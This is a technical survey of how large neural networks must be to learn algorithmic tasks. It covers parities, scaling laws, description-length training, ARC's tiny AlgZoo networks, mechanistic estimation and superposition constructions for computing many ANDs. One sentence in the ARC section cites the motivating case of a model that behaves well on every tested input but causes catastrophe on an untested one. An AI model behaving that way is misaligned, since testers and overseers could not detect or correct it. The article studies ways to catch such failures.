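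Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result than their conjecture. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and inputs drawn from a normal distribution, where the layers are trained separately using a modified form of gradient descent. It shows the sequence of plateaus only when the leaps get larger during training. For bits, the conjecture must also exclude some special choices of coefficients, because earlier work found staircases that networks do not learn at the expected speed. The researchers expect a network that can see the same examples repeatedly to need fewer of them, about n^(leap/2), but they have not proved this either.

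### Many parities of unequal frequency

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues combined many sparse parities into one task to model how a large network's loss falls with its size. Each input specifies one subtask, and the answer is the parity of the few bits that belong to that subtask. Some subtasks appear far more often than others.

A network gains little from partly learning a parity, so its error on each subtask falls abruptly from chance level to near zero. The average error over all subtasks can still fall smoothly. If the i-th most frequent subtask appears with probability proportional to i^(−1−α), for some positive α, a short calculation gives the shape of the average curve.

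1. Suppose that each subtask takes c parameters and that the network learns the most frequent ones first. With N parameters it learns m = N/c of them.
2. A subtask it has not learned costs 1 bit of cross-entropy whenever it appears, since the network can only guess. A subtask it has learned costs nothing.
3. The loss is then the total probability of all subtasks after the m-th. Replacing the sum by an integral of x^(−1−α) from m to infinity gives a loss proportional to m^(−α), and therefore to N^(−α).

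If α = 1/2 and the list of subtasks is endless, a network's loss is about 0.076 bits after it has learned 100 subtasks and 0.038 bits after it has learned 400. Halving the loss takes four times as many parameters at any point on the curve.

The same reasoning applies when data is limited. If the network needs a fixed number of examples of each subtask to learn it, D examples are enough to learn a number of subtasks proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). At α = 1/2, the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of D, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

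The calculation produces a power law because it assumes that the frequencies of skills follow one. It explains how sudden improvements on single skills can add up to a smooth curve, but not why skills should have those frequencies. The prefix task also consists of many small lookups, but their frequencies are different and its curve is not a power law. The calculation also assumes that all subtasks require the same resources and that learning one never makes another easier, though in a staircase it does.

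Huang and colleagues later mixed tasks at several frequencies into the training data of OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*. Only the larger models reliably learned the rare tasks. The Decoder describes an explanation in which a model with N neurons represents the N most useful features, and frequent, simple tasks come first. This supports the first step of the calculation, although simplicity matters as well as frequency. The experiment did not test the exponent.

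### Program length and the parameters needed to learn

*ListOps* is a set of nested operations on short lists of digits. For example, the sum modulo 10 of 7 and max(2, 5) is 2. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) uses it to look for the transformer with the fewest parameters that learns each operation, alone or in combination with others.

One could try to use the length of the shortest program for a task to predict how large a network must be to learn it. Suppose the number of parameters grew as the cube of program length. A program twice as long would then need a network eight times as large. Converting a circuit into a network gate by gate gives a size roughly proportional to the number of gates, so with cubic growth the learnability gap would widen as tasks get harder.

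The study's results on joint training don't fit any law based on program length alone. The sum modulo n was the hardest operation to learn by itself. Networks trained on the sum together with other operations, such as the maximum and the median, learned the sum more easily and needed fewer parameters to do so, even though a program for the sum, maximum and median is surely longer than a program for the sum alone.

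A network that can do all three tasks can also do the sum, so the smallest network that represents the joint task can't be smaller than the smallest one for the sum, at the same error on the sums. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* therefore found a change in which solutions training finds, while N(ε) for the sum stayed the same. The paper argues that the size needed depends on which algorithm the network learns. A plausible reason joint training helps is that finding a maximum or a median requires the order of the digits. A network that sees only sums modulo n receives each digit as an unrelated symbol and has to discover an order or similar structure from the sums.

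### Training for a short description

If training misses small solutions, one response is to change what it minimises. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared standard objectives with minimum description length, the principle that DeMoss and colleagues applied to grokking. The quantity to minimise is

|H| + |D : H|.

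Here |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, including its units, connections and weights, and |D : H| is the cross-entropy summed over the training data. Each weight is a fraction, encoded by its sign, numerator and denominator. A weight of 0.1, which is 1/10, therefore takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. An ordinary penalty on large weights would penalize 0.1 more.

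The tasks were *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A recurrent network had to predict the probability of each next symbol. For each language, the researchers started from a network that already gave the right probabilities, so the experiments tested whether an objective would keep a perfect solution, not whether it would help find one.

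A genetic algorithm then changed the networks at random and kept those with the best scores. The table compares the description-length objective with L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the weights. The percentages show how far the loss on new strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

| Language | Bits at the start | Bits after, description length | Bits after, L2 | Excess loss, description length | Excess loss, L2 |
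|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 139 | 139 | 600 | 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 113 | 113 | 1,140 | 0.1 | 10.7 |
| Nested brackets, two types | 579 | 327 | 2,248 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| A fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 1,330 | 2.0 | 21.0 |

The L2 networks fitted the training strings better than the true rule does, by memorizing chance patterns in the sample. All four gave zero probability to some symbol that did occur, which makes the loss infinite. The researchers replaced such zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so the exact size of the networks' excess loss depends partly on that choice.

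Much of the excess loss under L2 came from letting the networks grow. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, the excess was at most 1.2 per cent for the three languages that require only counting, including the first two in the table. It was still 11.2 per cent for the language with two types of brackets and 39.3 per cent for the English fragment.

Abudy and colleagues conclude that their objective selects perfect solutions over approximations, but their own figures for two types of brackets show that it tolerates some error when data is limited. The search that changed only weights had found a 490-bit network with no excess loss. The description-length search instead chose a 327-bit network with a 2 per cent excess. This network is 163 bits smaller and adds only about 9 bits to the description of the training data, so the total description is shorter. The perfect network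 would give the shorter total only if the training set were roughly 19 times as large, assuming that the extra bits per string stayed the same.

Gradient descent can't minimise |H|, because the length of a fraction jumps when its value changes slightly. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001, for example, turns 1/10 into 1,001/10,000. The researchers therefore used gradient descent only with the standard objectives, on three of the languages. The networks moved away from the perfect solutions in every case, though often not far. For one type of brackets, the excess loss rose from 0.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent without a penalty and to 4.4 per cent with an L2 penalty.

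These runs also show a weakness in the measure of size, which counts digits of the weights that hardly affect the output. On the language of a's and b's, training without a penalty lengthened the description of the weights from 274 to 5,524 bits, while the excess loss rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Most of the additional bits describe such digits. DeMoss and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding the weights as far as the loss allowed before measuring size.

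The choice of encoding is another difficulty, because encoding numbers or activation functions differently would change how some networks rank. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops asymptotically optimal description-length objectives for transformers. Asymptotic optimality is of little help with networks of a few hundred bits, where a constant difference between two encodings can determine which network has the shorter description.

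Neither program length nor description length accounts for the time a search takes. Specifying which four of 100 input bits are in a single product takes about 22 bits. Specifying a four-step staircase takes about 26, because the order of the input bits also matters. The single product is slightly simpler by both measures, but Abbe and colleagues estimate that gradient descent needs about 10,000 times as many steps to learn it as to learn the staircase.

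## Finding the second-largest number with tiny networks

Abudy and colleagues started from networks they already knew were correct. Training usually produces a network whose method is unknown and whose error researchers can only estimate, even if it has just a few hundred parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks to use as test cases. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

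ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position. The inputs are independent samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Size in this section means the number of parameters. Apart from one small proved minimum, the sizes come from trained or hand-built networks.

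Each network is recurrent, with d hidden neurons, and processes a list of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, as follows:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh · hₜ + W_hi · xₜ)

logits = W_oh · hₙ

The network outputs one logit for each position, and the position with the highest logit is its answer. W_hi has d weights, W_hh has d² and W_oh has nd, so the network has d + d² + nd parameters in total. ARC describes three of these networks in detail and also built improved versions by hand.

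| Hidden neurons | List length | Parameters | Trained accuracy, per cent | Guessing, per cent | Hand-built accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.992 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5 | 33 | 99.99 |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3 | 10 | 99, with 22 hidden neurons |

### Ten parameters and a small angle

With two inputs, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The network's answer depends on the sign of Δ, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. Δ should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

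The network has no biases, so Δ is linear within each of six wedges that meet at the origin of the x₀–x₁ plane. In every wedge, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. ARC checked that Δ always has the right sign in the four outer wedges. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there the network is right for every input only if a₀ = a₁. Training made the two coefficients equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

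The error rate follows from the angle between two lines.

1. The network changes its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. This line has slope a₀/a₁, which differs from 1 by about 2⁻¹¹.
2. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians. The angle between the network's boundary and the correct one is therefore about 2⁻¹².
3. The network is wrong between the two lines. They enclose one thin wedge on each side of the origin, with a total angle of 2⁻¹¹.
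4. Two independent normal inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the fraction of wrong answers is 2⁻¹¹/2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. All the mistakes are near-ties, such as 1.0000 against 1.0003.

The hand-built version uses only the weights 1 and −1. Its two neurons end with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting the second from the first gives position 0 a logit of x₁ − x₀, and the reverse subtraction gives position 1 a logit of x₀ − x₁. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher logit.

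Two hidden neurons are the minimum for this architecture at any error tolerance below 1/8. A single neuron would be zero after the first step for half of all values of x₀, and the answer would then depend only on the sign of x₁. When both numbers have the sign that makes the neuron zero, as they do a quarter of the time, the network would give the same answer whichever was larger. Training therefore reached the smallest possible size for a low error, but it didn't find the exact weights.

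### Running and leave-one-out maxima

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what five of the sixteen hidden neurons compute. Neurons 2 and 4 keep a running maximum. After some rescaling, which doesn't change the network's output, they approximately follow these rules when a new number x arrives:

n₂ becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ becomes ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Suppose n₂ + n₄ equals m, the largest number so far (or zero, if all were negative). When the next number, x, arrives, n₂ becomes m and n₄ becomes ReLU(x − m), which equals max(x, m) − m. Their sum is then max(x, m), the new maximum. The exact ReLU networks for finding a maximum use the same identity, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

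Three more neurons build on this pair:

n₆ becomes ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇ becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

n₁ becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 2 is always one number behind the running maximum, so neuron 6 holds the maximum of all the numbers except the one just before x, minus x. Neuron 7 holds the full maximum minus x. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before x. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the idealised rules give these values.

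| New number | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

After the third number, adding 0.3 back to neurons 7 and 6 gives 1.2 and 0.5. Neuron 6 leaves out the second number, which lowers the maximum from 1.2 to 0.5, so the second number must be the largest so far. Leaving out any other number would not change the maximum. A full set of these *leave-one-out maxima* therefore gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest.

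ARC's hand-built network uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. These maxima count every negative number as zero, so they can't identify the second-largest number if it is negative. That happens in 11 of every 1,024 lists, about 1 per cent. This could account for nearly all of the remaining error, although ARC doesn't give a cause.

The hand-built network has 22 + 22² + 10 × 22 = 726 parameters and an error of about 1 per cent, while the trained network has 432 parameters and an error of 4.7 per cent. Neither result rules out a smaller network with the same error.

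ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. Most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, and the approximations are less accurate for the more complex neurons.

### When an explanation is good enough

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a way to estimate how well the network performs. A *mechanistic estimate* deduces a network's average performance from its weights rather than inferring it from examples. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC concedes that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

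ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts sampling with mechanistic estimation using a function of n bits whose structure suggests an average output of 0. In the example, the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would count only those 100 outputs as 1 and give an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, unless analysis of the function's structure had revealed a reason for the other outputs to be 1 too.

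ARC's first test compares a mechanistic estimate of a network's error rate with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. If the true error rate is p, testing the network on N random lists gives an estimate with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. A mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger. ARC conjectures that some method can always pass, given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks.

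Sampling is a strong competitor for small networks. The 432-parameter network needs about 2,900 multiplications per list, so testing 10,000 lists takes about 29 million. A laptop can do this in well under a second, and the estimate is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

For the ten-parameter network, calculating the angle takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to measure the error rate. But a small squared error is not very impressive when mistakes are this rare. An estimated error rate of zero is off by only 1 in 13,000, and sampling needs about 13,000 lists to do equally well. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives a similar example of a lock that opens with only one combination, where guessing that it never opens takes no work and is almost exactly right.

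The second test, *surprise accounting*, measures how many coincidences remain after the explanation. It adds two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that had to be checked for the explanation and that could have turned out otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the network's performance still is given those facts. Together, the terms resemble the description length that Abudy and colleagues minimised, with the explanation in place of the network and the remaining unlikelihood in place of the unexplained data.

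ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit of explanation but makes TRUE more likely, which reduces the total of explanation and remaining surprise to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. Checking this gate by gate brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

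For the ten-parameter network, the tally is as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the two central wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons and deriving the general form of Δ add no surprise, because both steps work for any weights. The surprise given the explanation is close to zero, because the calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly.

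ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. ARC finds it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits, since training probably had to make the central coefficients nearly equal, but ARC did not measure the number. The total surprise also depends on the assumed alternatives; for example, an OR gate adds one bit only if it could equally well have been an AND gate.

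Checking every linear piece would not work for larger networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the ten-parameter network.

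### Proofs that guarantee an accuracy

Unlike a mechanistic estimate, which can be wrong, a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. Their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

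Each transformer's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use knowledge of this mechanism to varying degrees. Each strategy is a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights, with an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

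| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, per cent (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees almost as much. It works because attention takes a weighted average of its inputs. As a result, if the transformer answers correctly on certain simpler lists made from a list's numbers, it must also answer correctly on the original list.

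Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 makes the guarantee much weaker, because the program then has to assume the worst case for each part of the calculation, even when the worst cases can't occur together. For example, one part may be at its worst when an input is 5 and another when that input is 60. Separating out the effect of the shared input beforehand raises the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent and keeps the proof about the same length.

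Small errors cause a similar problem. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simpler approximation, the actual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not add up.

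ARC funded this work but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It would assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has found a connection, rather than assume the worst about every interaction. ARC applied this approach to the same kind of transformer, with an analysis that roughly follows the second proof, and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. However, an undiscovered connection could make such an estimate too high or too low.

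### The 432-parameter challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically, at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough. No one seems to have published a complete answer, but two readers made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*.

One reader found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 before the ReLU are each close to a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (or zero, if the second-largest is negative). The weights depend only on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula explains 99.2 per cent of the variation in the activations, though only about 95 per cent for some subsets.

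Martin Keane studied how the network tracks positions. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. The hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy.

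Someone replied asking whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then showed that the network is linear given which neurons are active at each step, but he did not derive an accuracy.

The trained network may be hard to explain partly because it is small. ARC's design needs 22 neurons to compute the ten maxima separately, but the trained network has only 16, so some of its neurons probably serve several purposes. A larger network trained on the same task might be easier to explain.

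ARC made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for untrained multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary fully connected networks. The method uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

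The method tracks the distribution of neuron activations from layer to layer through its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how the distribution differs from a normal distribution. These differences are small in a wide random network, so the method can ignore all cumulants above a chosen order. Including higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

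For networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, reaching a typical error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε² with sampling and n/ε² with the best version of the method. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to shrink at least as fast as 1/n. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations to reach the same error.

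According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimise it for the hardware. Its advantage is larger for rare events. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

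These results don't solve the 432-parameter challenge, because that network is trained, narrow and recurrent. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons, because they reuse the same weights at every step. ARC also has methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including the intersections of random half-spaces in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. However, the researcher at ARC writes that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of structure that a network learns in training.

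### Understanding a network without knowing its exact error

Many people would say they understood a network long before they could calculate its error rate. Gross and colleagues identified how their transformers find a maximum and confirmed it experimentally. For instance, removing the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers left accuracy essentially unchanged. One short proof guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy, but that doesn't make their description wrong. Nanda and colleagues likewise discovered how networks add modulo a prime without proving how often the networks are right.

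ARC's incomplete account of the 432-parameter network was also useful, because it led to a hand-built design with about a fifth of the error, though with more neurons. Sampling estimates the average accuracy reliably and with little compute, so there is little practical need to derive it from the weights.

A stricter standard is much easier to justify when mistakes are rare and harmful. For example, Liu and colleagues found rare errors in transformers storing one bit, and a correct description of what the attention usually does would not have revealed how often it fails. ARC is mainly concerned with a similar but more serious case, in which a model behaves well on every input anyone tests but would cause a catastrophe on some other input.

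An explanation that meets ARC's standard might not help a person understand the network. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so only an algorithm could use it.

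## Computing many ANDs at once with few neurons

ARC's 432-parameter network may be hard to explain because some of its neurons probably serve several purposes. The *universal AND* task is a simpler setting for studying how neurons can do this. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni posed it in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. Each of m inputs is 0 or 1, only a few are 1 (active) at once, and the network must output the AND of every pair. That makes m(m − 1)/2 outputs, or 499,500 for a thousand inputs.

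Networks plausibly need to compute many ANDs. For example, to retrieve facts about Michael Jordan, a language model has to respond to the first name and surname together, because either name alone could belong to someone else.

The obvious network computes each pair's AND exactly with its own neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But far fewer neurons are enough if few inputs are active and small errors are acceptable. Researchers call computing more nonlinear functions than the network has neurons *computation in superposition*. *Superposition* by itself means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions.

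Size in this section means the number of hidden neurons, unless stated otherwise. The sizes come from constructions, proved lower bounds and trained networks.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give each neuron a random group of inputs.

1. Each input joins each neuron's group with probability p, always with weight 1.
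2. Each neuron counts the active inputs in its group, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of them are active.
3. To read off the AND of x and y, the final linear layer averages all the neurons whose groups contain both.

With d neurons, about dp² groups contain both x and y. If only x and y are active, the neurons for these groups all output 1 and the reading is exact. Because the ANDs share neurons, any other active input interferes with the reading. It belongs to a fraction p of the same groups and raises the output of those neurons by 1.

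For example, with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each neuron reads about 50 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 25 neurons. The table gives the average reading when s inputs are active in total.

| Active inputs in the pair | Average reading | With s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1.10 |
| One | (s − 1)p | 0.15 |
| Neither | About s(s − 1)p²/2 | 0.015 |

Individual readings scatter around these averages, because an active input can belong to more or fewer of a pair's 25 groups. When one input of the pair is active, the standard deviation is

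√((s − 1) · p(1 − p) / dp²) = √(3 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 25) ≈ 0.075.

When both inputs are active, the reading is at least 1. A cutoff at 0.9 therefore separates the cases by about ten standard deviations. This network uses a fiftieth as many neurons as the obvious one.

If each pair shares n neurons however large the network is, then p = √(n/d), and the average interference is about s · √(n/d). It is proportional to the number of active inputs and inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of neurons. Increasing the number of neurons from 10,000 to 40,000 lowers the average reading for a half-active pair from 0.15 to 0.075, but lowers the scatter only from 0.075 to 0.054.

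When 20 inputs are active, the original network's readout for half-active pairs averages 0.95 and often exceeds 1. The readout for a fully active pair with no other active inputs is exactly 1, so a single cutoff can no longer separate half-active pairs from fully active ones. The size-error curve for this task therefore depends on how many inputs can be active.

The total number of inputs, m, does not appear in these formulas and matters only because every pair needs enough shared neurons. With a million inputs and the same 10,000 neurons, about seven of the 500 billion pairs would share no neuron.

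Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed limit on active inputs, a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸/ε² is enough to keep the error of every output below ε. This number grows slowly with m, but at ordinary sizes it is far larger than necessary. If the constant factor is 1, it would be about 500 million neurons for a thousand inputs and ε = 0.1, a thousand times as many as in the obvious network.

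Hänni and colleagues show that the groups don't have to be designed. A layer with normally distributed random weights also works, with the same number of neurons up to logarithmic factors. The readout adds the neurons that give x and y weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. This is a reason for caution in interpretability research, where a common test is to train a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of neurons that detects some feature. A probe can succeed even if the network never learned to compute the feature and doesn't use it.

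### How few neurons are possible

Inside a larger network, the inputs may be in superposition because the previous layer was also too narrow to give each one its own neuron. In this case, Hänni and colleagues first recover approximate inputs and then form the random groups. This raises the number of neurons needed to about √m/ε², up to powers of log m.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds for such computation. In its version of the task, the network computes a particular list of m′ ANDs, and both inputs and outputs are in superposition. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 2 to the power 189,000 ordered lists of 10,000 different pairs. By a counting argument like Shannon's, nearly all of these lists require at least about 189,000 bits of parameters. If the parameters are 8-bit weights in a single layer that connects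 n neurons to n others, n must be at least 154.

In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. With square layers and a constant number of bits per weight, this requires at least √(m′ log m′) neurons, up to a constant factor. The bounds have the same form even if the network may be wrong on any fixed fraction of inputs below one half.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches this limit and makes no errors, provided at most two inputs are active. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to them. This works well for inputs that appear in only a few ANDs, but inputs that appear in many would cause too much interference, so each of those gets its own reusable code, similar to the random groups above. Each neuron in the compressed code should hold a whole number, so the network can remove noise by rounding each neuron's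 value before the noise builds up.

The table compares these results, ignoring constant factors and, for Hänni and colleagues, powers of log m.

| Result | Active inputs | Error allowed | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | Any number | None | m²/2 |
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | Fixed limit | Below ε on every output | 1/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | Fixed limit | Below ε on every output | √m/ε² |
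| Adler and Shavit, construction | At most two | None | √m′ · log m′ |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | At most two | Wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, below half | √(m′ log m′) |

The lower bound limits the number of parameters, so the second row doesn't break it, even though its neuron count hardly grows with the number of outputs. Hänni and colleagues use a final layer with a separate set of weights for every output, and those weights don't count as neurons. In Adler and Shavit's setting, the outputs have to stay compressed, so there is no such layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that seemingly conflicting bounds in superposition research often assume different ways of reading the features, different distributions of inputs or different permitted errors.

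In the exact construction, allowing up to v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2ᵛ · log m, and v · 2ᵛ is already 10,240 when v is 10. The lower bound also shows that computing features takes far more neurons than representing them. A layer of n neurons can represent a number of features exponential in n, but can compute only about n²/log n.

### From single gates to whole circuits

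A layer that computes ANDs can also be used to compute other gates, because x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y), and x XOR y equals x + y − 2(x AND y). Hänni and colleagues therefore stack these layers to emulate deep circuits. Errors could grow exponentially from layer to layer, so they insert an error-correcting layer after each one.

If at most s of the m gates in each layer of a circuit are active at once, the circuit fits into a network of width about m^(2/3) · s², again ignoring powers of log m. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit and can fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. For a million gates per layer, the width is 10,000 · s², which is fewer than one neuron per gate only if s is less than ten.

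Real language models may also correct errors. Hänni and colleagues mention that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, barely affect its output, but they consider this weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who report error correction specific to individual features in large language models.

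In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the approach from Boolean gates to whole neural networks. They found that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, while one that connects 10 to 10 has 100. By parameter count, there could be room for about 10,000 small networks, compared with 100 if each needed its own neurons. Small networks can share neurons because each connection has its own weight, and different networks use different combinations of connections. As with the ANDs, the interference becomes too large if more than a few of the small networks are active at once.

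### What training found on the AND task

None of these constructions shows whether ordinary training would find a similar solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the universal AND task with 100 inputs, of which three were usually active. The inputs were not in superposition. One layer of ReLU neurons computed the shared values, and a linear layer computed the answers from them. The main experiments used 1,000 neurons, about a fifth of the 4,950 that the obvious network would need. Other experiments used between 20 and 10,000.

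Almost all pairs are inactive on any input, so a network could get a low average error by always outputting 0. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally.

Training found a dense solution, in which every neuron received every input and contributed to every output. Each input weight was close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs x and y, the two possible weights on each divide the neurons into four classes. To show how these classes combine, Newgas leaves out interference and adds a bias of 0.05.

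| Class of neuron | Neither active | Only x active | Only y active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight 0.1 for both | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁: 0.1 for x, −0.25 for y | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂: −0.25 for x, 0.1 for y | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: weight −0.25 for both | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND of x and y. The other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but averaging over hundreds of neurons in the readout reduces this noise. Other combinations of the same four classes give XOR or any other function of two bits.

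Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is proportional to s²/d, so the typical error is proportional to s/√d and would halve with four times as many neurons. The trained networks fit this estimate, at least in outline, since networks of nearly all sizes used the same design and the smaller ones had more noise. Even with enough neurons for one per pair, training spread every AND over all of them.

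The design broke down at about ten or more active inputs, especially in networks with 100 neurons or fewer. Some networks added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4, which gives 0.8 when both are active and 0.4 when only one is. In others, the first layer stayed at its random starting weights and only the readout changed during training.

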